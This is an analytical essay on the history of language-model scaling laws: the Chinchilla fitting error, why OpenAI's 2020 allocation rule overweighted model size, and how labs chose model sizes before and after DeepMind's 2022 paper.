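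### The mistake in the fitted formula

The formula's estimate of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget was odd. A model that size could train on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter, three times the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to a slight curve in their data, which suggested that the best size grows more slowly at large budgets. Their fitting procedure also gave more weight to the larger runs.

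A mistake in the fitting was a better explanation. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they extracted it from a chart in the paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five outliers with very little text per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the rest. Their version fitted far better:

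L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The range in the table above was also suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500.

After the first version of their study came out in April 2024, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, confirmed what had gone wrong. A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the total error, and stops when further steps barely reduce it. DeepMind's researchers had averaged the error over their runs instead of adding it up. This made the error, and each improvement in it, hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. The same fault made the range too narrow. The researchers had estimated the range by refitting the formula to random samples of the runs, but each refit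 stopped close to where it started, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

Rounding made the published formula even less accurate. Comments in the paper's source file give β as 0.2849, but the published value is 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, that difference inflates the data term by about 13 percent.

The correction strengthened DeepMind's main finding. With the refitted constants, the size exponent is 0.51, and the best model for Gopher's budget has about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which nearly matches Chinchilla and agrees with the other two methods. The refit also raises the estimate of the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. The error was a bigger concern for studies that had used the faulty formula for other purposes. Besiroglu and colleagues list several, including some of Epoch AI's own, on questions such as how much smaller to make a model that many people will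 use.

### Do the parameter counts matter?

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts the Chinchilla paper lists for 50 models all differ from the counts given by applying a standard formula to the models' listed dimensions. The differences average 7.4 percent and reach 15.2 percent.

A formula with five attention matrices in each layer instead of four matches 44 of the 50 models. The fifth matrix probably comes from the way DeepMind's models represent the distance between tokens. Gopher's published dimensions give 258 billion parameters without this matrix and 280 billion, the official figure, with it.

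Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with all three sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts and found that multiplying them all by the same number changed the best ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio drift as compute grew, because it changed the counts for small models proportionally more than those for large models. But the errors had to be large to overturn the result, and the group concluded that labs could still rely on DeepMind's rule.

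That is good evidence that a counting error did not produce the ratio. But the study reanalysed DeepMind's original runs, so it can't show that a ratio of 20 is right for other text or model designs. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues that found a lower ratio works best with higher-quality data.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind used small training runs to predict that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. The largest budget in its fixed-budget experiments was about a two-hundredth of Gopher's. To test the prediction, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model, choosing the top of the range partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text.

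Gopher and Chinchilla had roughly equal compute budgets. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, Gopher took 6 × 280 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 5.0 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took 17 percent more. DeepMind's more detailed counts for Gopher are higher, at 5.76 × 10^23 in one paper and 6.3 × 10^23 in the next, so the 17 percent difference is within the uncertainty in these counts.

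Chinchilla did better on nearly everything:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts, with five examples) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

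Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, on three of the four common-sense tests that have scores for both. Because Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, it needs about a quarter of the compute to produce each token.

The refitted formula explains where Gopher's budget went wrong:

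| Part of the predicted loss | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| From limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| From limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's removable loss came from a shortage of training text. For the same extra compute, more text would have lowered its loss nearly three times as much as more parameters would have. For Chinchilla, the two gains are almost equal, as they should be when compute is split optimally between parameters and text. According to the formula, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need about 2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla.

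But the predicted difference in total loss is only 1.3 percent, and Chinchilla's extra 17 percent of compute accounts for about a sixth of that. It is a little surprising that such a small difference came with gains of 7 to 11 points on several tests. A better split may not be the only reason for the gains.

DeepMind also used a newer optimizer for Chinchilla and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. These changes clearly lowered the loss of a model with 680 million parameters without any change in its size or data. The paper doesn't separate their effect at full scale from that of the split between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. They therefore put more weight on tests such as MMLU than on predicting text.

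DeepMind also ran a much smaller but fairer test of how to split compute between model size and training data. For 10^21 operations, OpenAI's rule recommended a model of 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's recommended one of 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and proportions. The smaller model, trained on about 60 billion tokens, had a lower loss than the larger one, trained on about 35 billion. DeepMind had only two comparable runs at full scale and none in between.

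### What determined Gopher's size?

Gopher was about 60 percent larger than GPT-3 and was trained on the same number of tokens. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, all trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's MassiveText collection held about 2.35 trillion tokens, so Gopher used only 13 percent of it.

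The choice of 300 billion tokens almost certainly came from OpenAI. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that many large models had been trained on about that many tokens, following OpenAI's scaling paper and GPT-3's setup, and they listed Gopher among them. In an April 2022 post, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, four of them said that DeepMind too had tried to improve performance by making models larger.

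It is less likely that DeepMind calculated Gopher's size of 280 billion parameters from OpenAI's formulas. For Gopher's compute budget, those formulas give between about 130 and 730 billion parameters, depending on the version and the batch size. Gopher falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any large model. Gopher also used more compute than GPT-3, and DeepMind put all of the increase into model size, while OpenAI's rule would have put some of it into data.

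Gopher's dimensions suggest a simpler explanation. DeepMind may have taken the token count from GPT-3 and then picked the largest convenient model its chips could train in the time available. Gopher has 80 layers with a width of 16,384, which is a power of two and four times the width of the next model down. Engineers like powers of two because they divide evenly across chips. Chinchilla has the same 80 layers at half the width.

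### Gopher's missing year

DeepMind had Gopher for about a year before announcing it publicly. Gopher's model card, a standard summary of how a lab built a model, dates the model to December 2020. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced it on December 8, 2021, along with work on ethics and on retrieval, which lets a model look up text.

Ordinary work may explain some of the delay, since Rae and colleagues evaluated the models on 152 tasks and studied toxic language and bias at length. But the year-long delay misled people about the pace of progress. In 2021 more than 70 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2022 would be 57.1 percent, when Gopher, which scores 60.0 percent, already existed. In a forum discussion titled *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3*, one commenter noticed the date and pointed out that a shorter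 gap between the two models would make the jump in training efficiency look more abrupt.

The Gopher paper also contains a hint of the later correction. Rae and colleagues plotted their models' losses against size, and the models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters fell roughly on a straight line. On many datasets, though, Gopher did noticeably worse than the line predicted. They wrote that Gopher was "either under-trained or the trend deviates from a power law at this scale". In hindsight, undertraining is the obvious explanation, because the 7.1-billion-parameter model was trained on 42 tokens per parameter and Gopher on one.

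Gopher could also have fallen off the line because DeepMind had stored its parameters in a low-precision number format. DeepMind later found that many updates were too small to register in that format. The plot gave DeepMind a reason to investigate, but DeepMind could not have derived the new rule from it.

### When did DeepMind find the new rule?

The experiments can't have started before November 2020, when DeepMind collected the web pages and code in MassiveText, because all the main runs used that data. Training hundreds of models also took time, so DeepMind must have known the result for less than 16 months before publishing it.

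DeepMind knew the rule at least a couple of months before publishing it, because its researchers used the rule to choose Chinchilla's size. If each chip sustained 100 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for the newer of the two types they used, training Chinchilla took 68 days on a thousand chips or 17 days on four thousand. The researchers then had to test the model and write the paper. Chinchilla's model card dates the model to March 2022. If training ended then, as seems to be the case for the date on Gopher's card, they published within weeks and must have settled on the rule by about January.

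Several clues favour a date in the second half of 2021:

- In February 2022, DeepMind researchers released a paper on scaling laws for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Nineteen of its authors also wrote the Chinchilla paper. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it used a fixed number of training tokens and may have underestimated the benefits of its approach as a result. The team is unlikely to have designed those experiments that way if it already had the new rule.
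- The Gopher paper says that future work would stop simplifying certain characters, such as exponents, when splitting text into tokens. Chinchilla's tokenizer made exactly this change, so DeepMind may not have begun training Chinchilla when it wrote that passage.
- Chinchilla's researchers slightly changed the mix of text to allow for a longer run, halving the share of Wikipedia, for example, so that the model would not see the same articles too often. According to the paper, all the scaling runs used this new mix. If so, the team already expected to train for longer when it set up those runs, perhaps because of earlier trials.

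None of these clues is strong, and the last one suggests that the suspicion came before the measurements. Together they make a gap of three to nine months more likely than a gap of 15 months. OpenAI probably used its own laws for a similar period, one to seven months, before publishing them.

It also means the experiments were probably well under way when DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021. The Chinchilla paper's four lead authors, Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre, also co-wrote the Gopher paper. At least some of them probably suspected by then that Gopher was several times too large. The Gopher paper mentions possible undertraining only in an appendix, and a lab that copied Gopher's design that winter would have repeated the mistake. DeepMind may have been keeping the finding secret, or the team may just have been cautious about a result it had not yet tested at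 full scale.

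## Why was the 2020 allocation rule wrong, and who noticed before DeepMind published?

OpenAI's rule put too much compute into model size because its researchers undercounted the compute that small models use and trained those models with unsuitable settings. Later experiments mostly rule out DeepMind's explanation, which blamed the learning-rate schedule. No public document shows that anyone outside DeepMind had found the error before March 2022, though OpenAI seems to have lost some interest in much larger models by September 2021.

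An allocation rule's exponent is the slope of a line on logarithmic axes. A mistake that shifts every point equally doesn't change the slope, so any explanation of why the 2020 exponent was wrong has to involve a mistake that affected small and large runs differently.

### The learning-rate schedule

In OpenAI's typical run of 131 billion tokens, the learning rate rose over the first 3,000 updates, a phase called warmup, then fell along a smooth curve to zero at the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used a model's loss partway through a run to estimate what it could do with less compute.

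Hoffmann and colleagues objected to this. A network reaches a lower loss as its updates shrink, so a run whose schedule ends at 10 billion tokens beats one that is 10 billion tokens into a 131-billion-token schedule. They argued that OpenAI had therefore underrated short runs, and that this helped produce a rule that increases model size too fast as compute grows. *(Mis)Fitting* recounts that they also pointed to their larger models and varied numbers of training tokens.

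DeepMind had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss but, as Porian and colleagues point out, not that it changes the best split between model size and data. If the wrong schedule harms every model about equally, the same model still has the lowest loss at each compute budget.

Porian's group tested the idea. At the budgets they studied, it was never worth training on more than 10 billion tokens, and by that point OpenAI's schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent, so the rate was effectively constant after warmup in all the runs that mattered. When the group gave each run a schedule that ended when the run did, the exponent for model size fell from 0.60 to 0.57, still well above DeepMind's 0.50. They eventually reached 0.50 without decaying the learning rate.

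Pearce and Song got a similar result with five tiny models of up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent rose slightly, from 0.46 with one schedule length for each model, as at OpenAI, to 0.49 with six, as at DeepMind. According to DeepMind's explanation, it should have fallen.

DeepMind was still right to match Chinchilla's learning rate schedule to the length of its training run. Porian and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate lowered the loss substantially, and that it still helped at larger compute budgets. But the schedule explains very little of DeepMind's disagreement with OpenAI.

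### The parameters that OpenAI didn't count

Kaplan's group left the embeddings out of both the parameter count and the compute. Looking up a token in the embedding table takes almost no compute. But OpenAI's models also used the table in their final step, to score each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, and that takes a lot of compute.

In a small model, that final step uses most of the compute. For example, a network with 4 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.8 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in the final table, so OpenAI's method would miss 89 percent of the network's compute. For a model the size of GPT-2, it misses about 5 percent. This mistake passes the test because it affects small runs far more than large ones.

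Pearce and Song worked out the effect on the exponent mathematically. They took DeepMind's formula for the loss and converted its parameter counts into OpenAI's with the relation

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. A model with 1 million parameters by OpenAI's count has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million has 20 million. An apparent tenfold increase in size is really an increase of 3.5 times, so under DeepMind's rule the model needs only 3.5 times as much data. A researcher using OpenAI's count would see size growing much faster than data. The missing compute also makes small models look cheap, and so worth training for longer than they really are.

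The result is a curve instead of a straight line, so the exponent depends on where on the curve someone measures it. These values follow from Pearce and Song's equations, with the corrected constants for DeepMind's formula:

| Parameters by OpenAI's count | Embeddings as a share of the total | Exponent for model size at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
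| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 175 billion | 0.2% | 0.51 |

A single straight line fitted across all of OpenAI's model sizes averages over the curve. When Pearce and Song fitted such a line to 20 simulated models of about those sizes, they got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants, compared with OpenAI's published 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five models and got 0.74 without counting the embeddings and 0.49 counting them.

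The simulation applies DeepMind's formula to models far smaller than any DeepMind trained. Its smallest model has about 0.4 million parameters in total, a hundredth as many as DeepMind's smallest. The five real models are nearer that size, but they process only 16 tokens at a time, so they are a limited check.

The omission may also explain why OpenAI left irreducible loss out of its compute formula. In the simulation, the loss of small models plotted against the undercounted compute closely resembles a pure power law, even though the formula that generated it includes irreducible loss.

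### Slow starts and oversized batches

Porian and colleagues recreated something close to OpenAI's set-up, then corrected one thing at a time. They did more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, one similar to OpenAI's and the other similar to part of DeepMind's.

Besides the missing final layer, they found that OpenAI's warmup was too long for small models, since it lasted 1.57 billion tokens whatever the model's size. At DeepMind's 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 79 million parameters should finish training before the warmup ends. A 5-million-parameter model should train on about 100 million tokens, which is 190 updates at OpenAI's batch size. By then, the learning rate would have reached only about 6 percent of its planned peak.

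Small models therefore had to train for far longer than was efficient to get through the warmup, which made small budgets seem to need a lot of data. As budgets grew, the best amount of data then appeared to grow slowly and the best model size quickly. Porian's group fixed this by setting the warmup's length in tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

A run of 190 updates is also too short, a sign that the batches are too large. The group therefore chose a batch size and learning rate to suit each model size. At first this worked poorly with small batches, which make each adjustment noisier, so the group also had to change β₂, an optimizer setting that controls how long the size of past adjustments affects new ones.

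The exponent for model size fell as they made these changes. The last column follows from the exponents for the text resembling DeepMind's.

| Set-up | Text like OpenAI's | Text like DeepMind's | Growth in best model size with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Final layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
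| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Decay removed, optimizer tuned | 0.518 | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

When the group extrapolated the final version to Chinchilla's compute budget, the best model size was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's. The two text datasets gave similar answers at every step, so different training text, which some researchers had suggested as the cause, is unlikely to explain why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed.

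The exponents in the first row are close to 0.88, OpenAI's figure before it adjusted for batch size, rather than the 0.73 it published. That adjustment had much the same effect as the tuning in the last row. Porian and colleagues confirmed this by tuning the optimizer while putting the other two faults back, which gave an exponent of 0.717, very close to the published one. The faults left uncorrected in the published rule were therefore the uncounted final layer and the long warmup.

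### How far the two accounts agree

Pearce and Song call the two studies complementary, but the results differ on how much the counting matters. In Pearce and Song's simulation, it accounts for the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73, while in the experiments by Porian's group, correcting it lowered the exponent by only 0.13 to 0.17. Model size is probably part of the reason, because the count is most misleading for very small models and the simulation includes models with as few as 790 parameters, excluding embeddings. The order of the corrections may also matter because the faults overlap, so the steps in the table are not exact measures of each fault's effect.

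The explanation by Porian and colleagues is more convincing because it starts from a procedure like OpenAI's and reproduces both of OpenAI's exponents, raw and published. Pearce and Song didn't consider the warmup. If the counting alone raised the exponent to between 0.74 and 0.78, a long warmup should have pushed OpenAI's result even higher.

The study by Porian's group could be called circular, because they tuned their settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which is DeepMind's answer, and those settings might have favoured models trained at that ratio. The group replies that the original settings had already favoured longer runs among small models, because those runs had enough updates, so tuning for them separately would gain little. An estimate from their tuning data supports this. The tuned settings also gave a similar exponent on the second collection of text, which the group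 had not used for tuning. However, they didn't repeat the experiment with separate tuning at every ratio.

### Why OpenAI's error was hard to see

The faults barely showed in OpenAI's graph of loss against compute. Long warmup and large batches raised the loss of small runs by up to half a unit each, while leaving out the final layer understated their compute, which made them look better. Porian and colleagues found that these effects nearly cancelled, so the loss curve from the faulty set-up almost coincided with the one from the fully corrected set-up. But the same faults all pushed the allocation rule in one direction.

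As early as January 2020, a careful reader could have spotted the warmup problem in OpenAI's own paper. Porian's group point out that in one of its charts, the best number of updates for many budgets is below or close to the 3,000 updates of warmup. But the group wrote in 2024 that they knew of no published explanation for the disagreement except DeepMind's.

OpenAI didn't spot the error when it returned to the subject in October 2020. Its follow-up paper, on images, video and mathematics, again found exponents of about 0.73. According to Porian's group, OpenAI had tuned its smaller models better but still used the long warmup and the incomplete count. Getting the same number for several kinds of data must have been reassuring, but a flaw in the method can affect all the results.

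The length of the warmup and the method of counting were choices, and in 2019 Komatsuzaki had already proposed growing model size and data together. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), an essay on the dispute, is therefore too generous when it argues that any team running the study under the conditions of 2020 would have drawn the same biased curve. But it is fair to call the mistakes ordinary. Both matter less as models grow, so a lab would hardly have noticed them while training a large one.

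### "Scaling Laws, Honestly"

In July 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimization at OpenAI, published a blog post called "Scaling Laws, Honestly". The title plays on "Scaling Laws, Carefully", Weng's review from that June. Weng had discussed how researchers count parameters as the main explanation for the disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind. Almeida thinks they disagreed because a bug had made the original law wrong, not because their methods differed.

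The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives a detailed account of the post in 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* (2026, roughly "OpenAI's house collapses! Bug exposed in the original scaling law, a trillion in compute burned for nothing"). In this account, the error had three parts:

- OpenAI trained all its models on the same number of tokens, about 130 billion, which was plenty for small models and too little for large ones.
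- The learning rate fell towards zero at the end of each run, so the loss stopped improving and the models looked as if they had nothing more to learn.
- The paper stated that its results were largely independent of the learning-rate schedule. This was true for a fixed number of tokens but not for unlimited data, and it discouraged people from looking further.

This is essentially DeepMind's explanation again, and it doesn't fit the experiments by Porian and colleagues well. OpenAI derived its allocation rule from models early in their runs, long before the learning rate had fallen much. The large models also had enough tokens by DeepMind's standard. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 130 billion tokens, or 87 per parameter, more than four times DeepMind's ratio. The sentence about schedules was nearly right about decay's effect on the allocation rule, but wrong about warmup.

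Almeida's account partly agrees with theirs. OpenAI set the warmup in proportion to the full planned run, so planning every run to be very long did distort the results, but the distortion came from the start of the schedule rather than the end.

A fixed number of tokens could also have distorted the law for model size, but this can't be the main cause, because OpenAI also got 0.73 by drawing a line through its best runs, without using that law. The law applies to models trained until their loss nearly stops falling, and the largest models were furthest from that point. If this made the law's exponent too small, the rule that OpenAI derived from its formulas would have favoured size too much.

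Almeida's account is better evidence of what people noticed than of what caused the error. He admits that he missed the bug while working on optimization at OpenAI, because the learning-rate curve looked carefully designed. 新智元 also writes that quite a few people, including Almeida, had a vague feeling that something was off. His admission is probably more reliable than the report of a vague feeling, because such a feeling is easy to remember after the answer is public and people have less reason to invent a memory of missing something.

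Sander Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, helped draw attention to the post. He shared it as an interesting piece of history and wrote that the bug had probably led the industry to waste a lot of compute on oversized, undertrained models. 新智元 went much further, accusing OpenAI of deceiving the whole field. It also reported that a French model had reached a certain level of grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than an English one.

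According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, that last claim came from a reader's comment under Almeida's post, and a 2022 study that compared the two languages directly found French less efficient. The essay also says Almeida asked only for a corrective note on the original paper. That seems reasonable, given how many people still read the paper. Nothing in the later studies suggests that OpenAI deliberately misled anyone.

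### Did OpenAI already know?

The best evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind before DeepMind published is a September 2021 talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to an online meeting of about 250 people, mostly readers of the forum LessWrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a report from that year, Altman said GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use significantly more compute. He also predicted that many people would be surprised by how much more powerful AI could become without more parameters.

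That plan goes against the 2020 rule. With ten times GPT-3's compute, the rule calls for a model 5.4 times as large, or about 940 billion parameters. If OpenAI kept the model at 175 billion parameters and used all the extra compute to train it on more data, it would be trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter. Six months later, DeepMind recommended 20 tokens per parameter.

The source is weak, however, because The Decoder relied on one user's summary of an unrecorded event, and the user removed the summary at Altman's request. Altman may also have meant the compute a model uses to answer questions, not only the compute used in training. He expected progress to come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning (further training for particular uses). If Altman had known that GPT-3 had been trained on a tenth of the text it needed, he might have listed more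 text first, though he might also have chosen not to reveal it.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to avoid much larger models. By 2021 it was selling access to GPT-3 and to Codex, a version for programming, and a larger model takes more compute for every answer. Altman said the business was profitable but could not yet pay for the next generation of models, and that the available computing power would go to Codex. OpenAI might therefore have limited the size of its models even if it still believed the 2020 rule.

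OpenAI's own laws gave it another reason to use more data. The October 2020 follow-up made a new argument about the point where those laws contradict each other. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the scaling “inconsistency”* (2020), called the argument intuitive and appealing, and took it to mean that data would soon replace model size as the main limit on performance. OpenAI could therefore have planned to use more data in GPT-4 without realizing that any of its measurements were wrong, and without knowing the corrected rule, which applied to models of every size, including GPT-3.

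Some people also see a sign of private knowledge in OpenAI's work with Microsoft on a method called μTransfer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu of Microsoft led the work. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which describes it, has ten authors, five of them from OpenAI, including Nick Ryder, who also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. It appeared online in early March 2022, three weeks before DeepMind's paper, but *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) lists it in the proceedings of a 2021 conference, so OpenAI's staff must have known the results well before DeepMind published.

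The best learning rate changes with the width of a network. In one simple network, it shifted by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. The researchers changed how each layer's starting values and learning rate depend on width, so that the same settings suited narrow and wide networks. They could then tune a model with 40 million parameters and copy its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The new model beat the published results for that version, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the training.

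Some people at OpenAI thus knew by 2021 that the company had not tuned its GPT-3 models well. Poor tuning is one of the three faults that Porian's group found, but OpenAI had mostly corrected for it in its published rule. Porian's group also found that better tuning mainly helped small models, whereas μTransfer was a way to get more out of large ones. With μTransfer, wider networks did better throughout training, which if anything would have encouraged a reader at OpenAI to build bigger models.

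OpenAI probably did not know. Its October 2020 paper repeated the error. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, the people most likely to recheck the rule, then left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Almeida was still at OpenAI in March 2022, when it published its paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. He co-wrote that paper and worked on exactly the kind of settings at fault, but he says he missed the problem. Although a small team could have kept the result to itself, a correction that changed the company's largest training run would have been hard to hide from people who worked on training.

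OpenAI also published no model from before March 2022 that shows it using a new rule. GPT-4 is inconclusive because OpenAI has never disclosed the model's size or the amount of its training data, and because training finished in August 2022, which left OpenAI time to change its plan after reading DeepMind's paper.

OpenAI had therefore probably become doubtful about much larger models by late 2021, because of their cost and perhaps because it expected to reach its data limit. It is less likely to have measured the correct split. A dated memo or a table of training runs from 2021 could show that it had, but Altman's remarks alone do not.

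### Did people at Google know?

The evidence is weaker for Google, whose research staff worked separately from DeepMind at the time. In 2026 Michele Catasta, a former Google researcher, remarked that staff had discussed the bug while he was there. He did not say when, and he stayed until 2023, when he left for the software company Replit, so he could have meant conversations after March 2022, when DeepMind's paper was being widely discussed. He could also have meant a suspicion about learning rates rather than a measured rule.

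PaLM makes it less likely that Google knew early on that the 2020 rule was wrong. The model, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, only about 1.4 tokens per parameter. Catasta co-wrote the PaLM paper with Sharan Narang and others. Narang had also co-written Baidu's 2017 scaling paper, so the team had experience with scaling curves.

Training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, four to five times as much as Chinchilla. By DeepMind's rule, the best use of that compute was a model of about 150 billion parameters trained on 2.8 trillion tokens. The refitted version of DeepMind's formula implies that a model with the right proportions could have reached PaLM's loss with about 40 percent less training compute, and it would also have taken much less compute to run. If Google had known this, it would have needed a strong reason to train PaLM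 as it did.

Google may have had such reasons. Following the corrected rule would have required more than three times as much text, and PaLM also demonstrated that the company could train one model across thousands of chips. The final run lasted about two months, so Google must have settled the design by around the start of 2022, too early for anyone who discovered the problem later to change it. The people who discussed a bug may also have had no say over PaLM. But Catasta's remark is a recollection with no date, which makes it weaker evidence than the model itself, so it is more likely that Google's planners had not accepted the corrected rule when they committed to PaLM.

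## What did publication change for other labs?

DeepMind's 2022 paper changed how other labs built language models within about a year. OpenAI's 2020 paper had less effect of its own because GPT-3 followed four months later. Most of the labs that came next copied GPT-3 instead of using the paper's equations, so they also trained their models on too little text.

### Models before and after each paper

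The last column of this table divides each model's training compute by the least compute that would have achieved the same loss, according to Epoch AI's corrected version of DeepMind's formula. A value of 2 means that half the compute was unnecessary. The formula describes DeepMind's kind of model trained on DeepMind's text, so the values are only a rough guide for other labs' models.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute relative to the cheapest equal model |
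|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | Sept. 2019 | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 19 | 1.0 |
| *OpenAI's scaling paper* | *Jan. 2020* | | | | |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | Feb. 2020 | 17 billion | 157 billion | 9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | Aug. 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | Oct. 2021 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 | 2.5 |
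| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | Oct. 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| *DeepMind's Chinchilla paper* | *Mar. 2022* | | | | |
| OPT (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA, largest (Meta) | Feb. 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA, smallest (Meta) | Feb. 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 | 1.4 |
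| Cerebras-GPT, largest (Cerebras) | Mar. 2023 | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek LLM, largest (DeepSeek) | Jan. 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 30 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1, largest (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.1 |

Three of these models were too far along when the relevant paper appeared for it to have shaped them. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG less than three weeks after OpenAI's paper. Meta had finished training OPT by January 2022, before DeepMind's paper appeared, and BigScience began training BLOOM a few weeks before that paper.

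Megatron-LM happened to have almost exactly the ratio of training text to parameters that DeepMind recommended two and a half years later. Nvidia gave its models 300,000 updates of about half a million tokens each, which is the right amount of text for a model of about 8 billion parameters. Microsoft used the same amount for Turing-NLG.

Microsoft and Nvidia then built Megatron-Turing NLG together. It had 31 times as many parameters as Turing-NLG but less than twice as many training tokens, and by the formula, nearly two thirds of its compute was wasted. The companies wanted to show off their hardware and software for training huge models, which may explain part of the shift toward more parameters. The rest probably came from the scaling paper, GPT-3 or both.

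### The scaling paper or GPT-3?

GPT-3 seems to have been the main influence on the size of other labs' models, more than OpenAI's scaling equations. Jurassic-1, OPT and BLOOM all have between 175 and 178 billion parameters, close to GPT-3's 175 billion. For a compute budget like GPT-3's, the equations give anything from about 100 to 520 billion, depending on the version and the batch size. Three teams working from the equations would be unlikely to choose sizes within 2 percent of one another.

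What the teams wrote points the same way:

- AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, tried in part to reproduce the make-up of GPT-3's training text. It did change the model's shape, using 76 layers instead of 96, because of a separate study of how deep a network of a given size should be.
- Inspur, a Chinese maker of servers, began its paper on Yuan 1.0 with GPT-3's success at learning tasks from few or no examples, which it put down to scaling up the model, the data and the compute. (Huawei's Chinese model PanGu-α, with 200 billion parameters, had come out six months earlier.)
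- Microsoft and Nvidia announced their model as the "World's Largest and Most Powerful Generative Language Model".
- Meta built OPT so that outside researchers could study such a model, and wanted it to "roughly match the performance and sizes of the GPT-3 class of models".

Megatron-Turing NLG didn't follow the 2020 rule closely either. It had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but 10 percent fewer training tokens. Under the rule, a model three times as large should get about 50 percent more text. The rule already recommended too little text for large models, and Microsoft and Nvidia used even less.

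BLOOM is the clearest case of a team using the 2020 method. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, had about a million GPU hours on a French public supercomputer, enough for one large run. Its planners trained small models, fitted a curve as Kaplan and colleagues had, and extrapolated it to their budget of 4,500 petaflop/s-days. This gave 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens. They treated the parameter count as an upper limit and chose a model less than half that size, trained on more than twice as much text. The choice was fortunate, because by the corrected formula the recommended model would have used 3.3 times the necessary compute, compared with 1.5 times for BLOOM as built.

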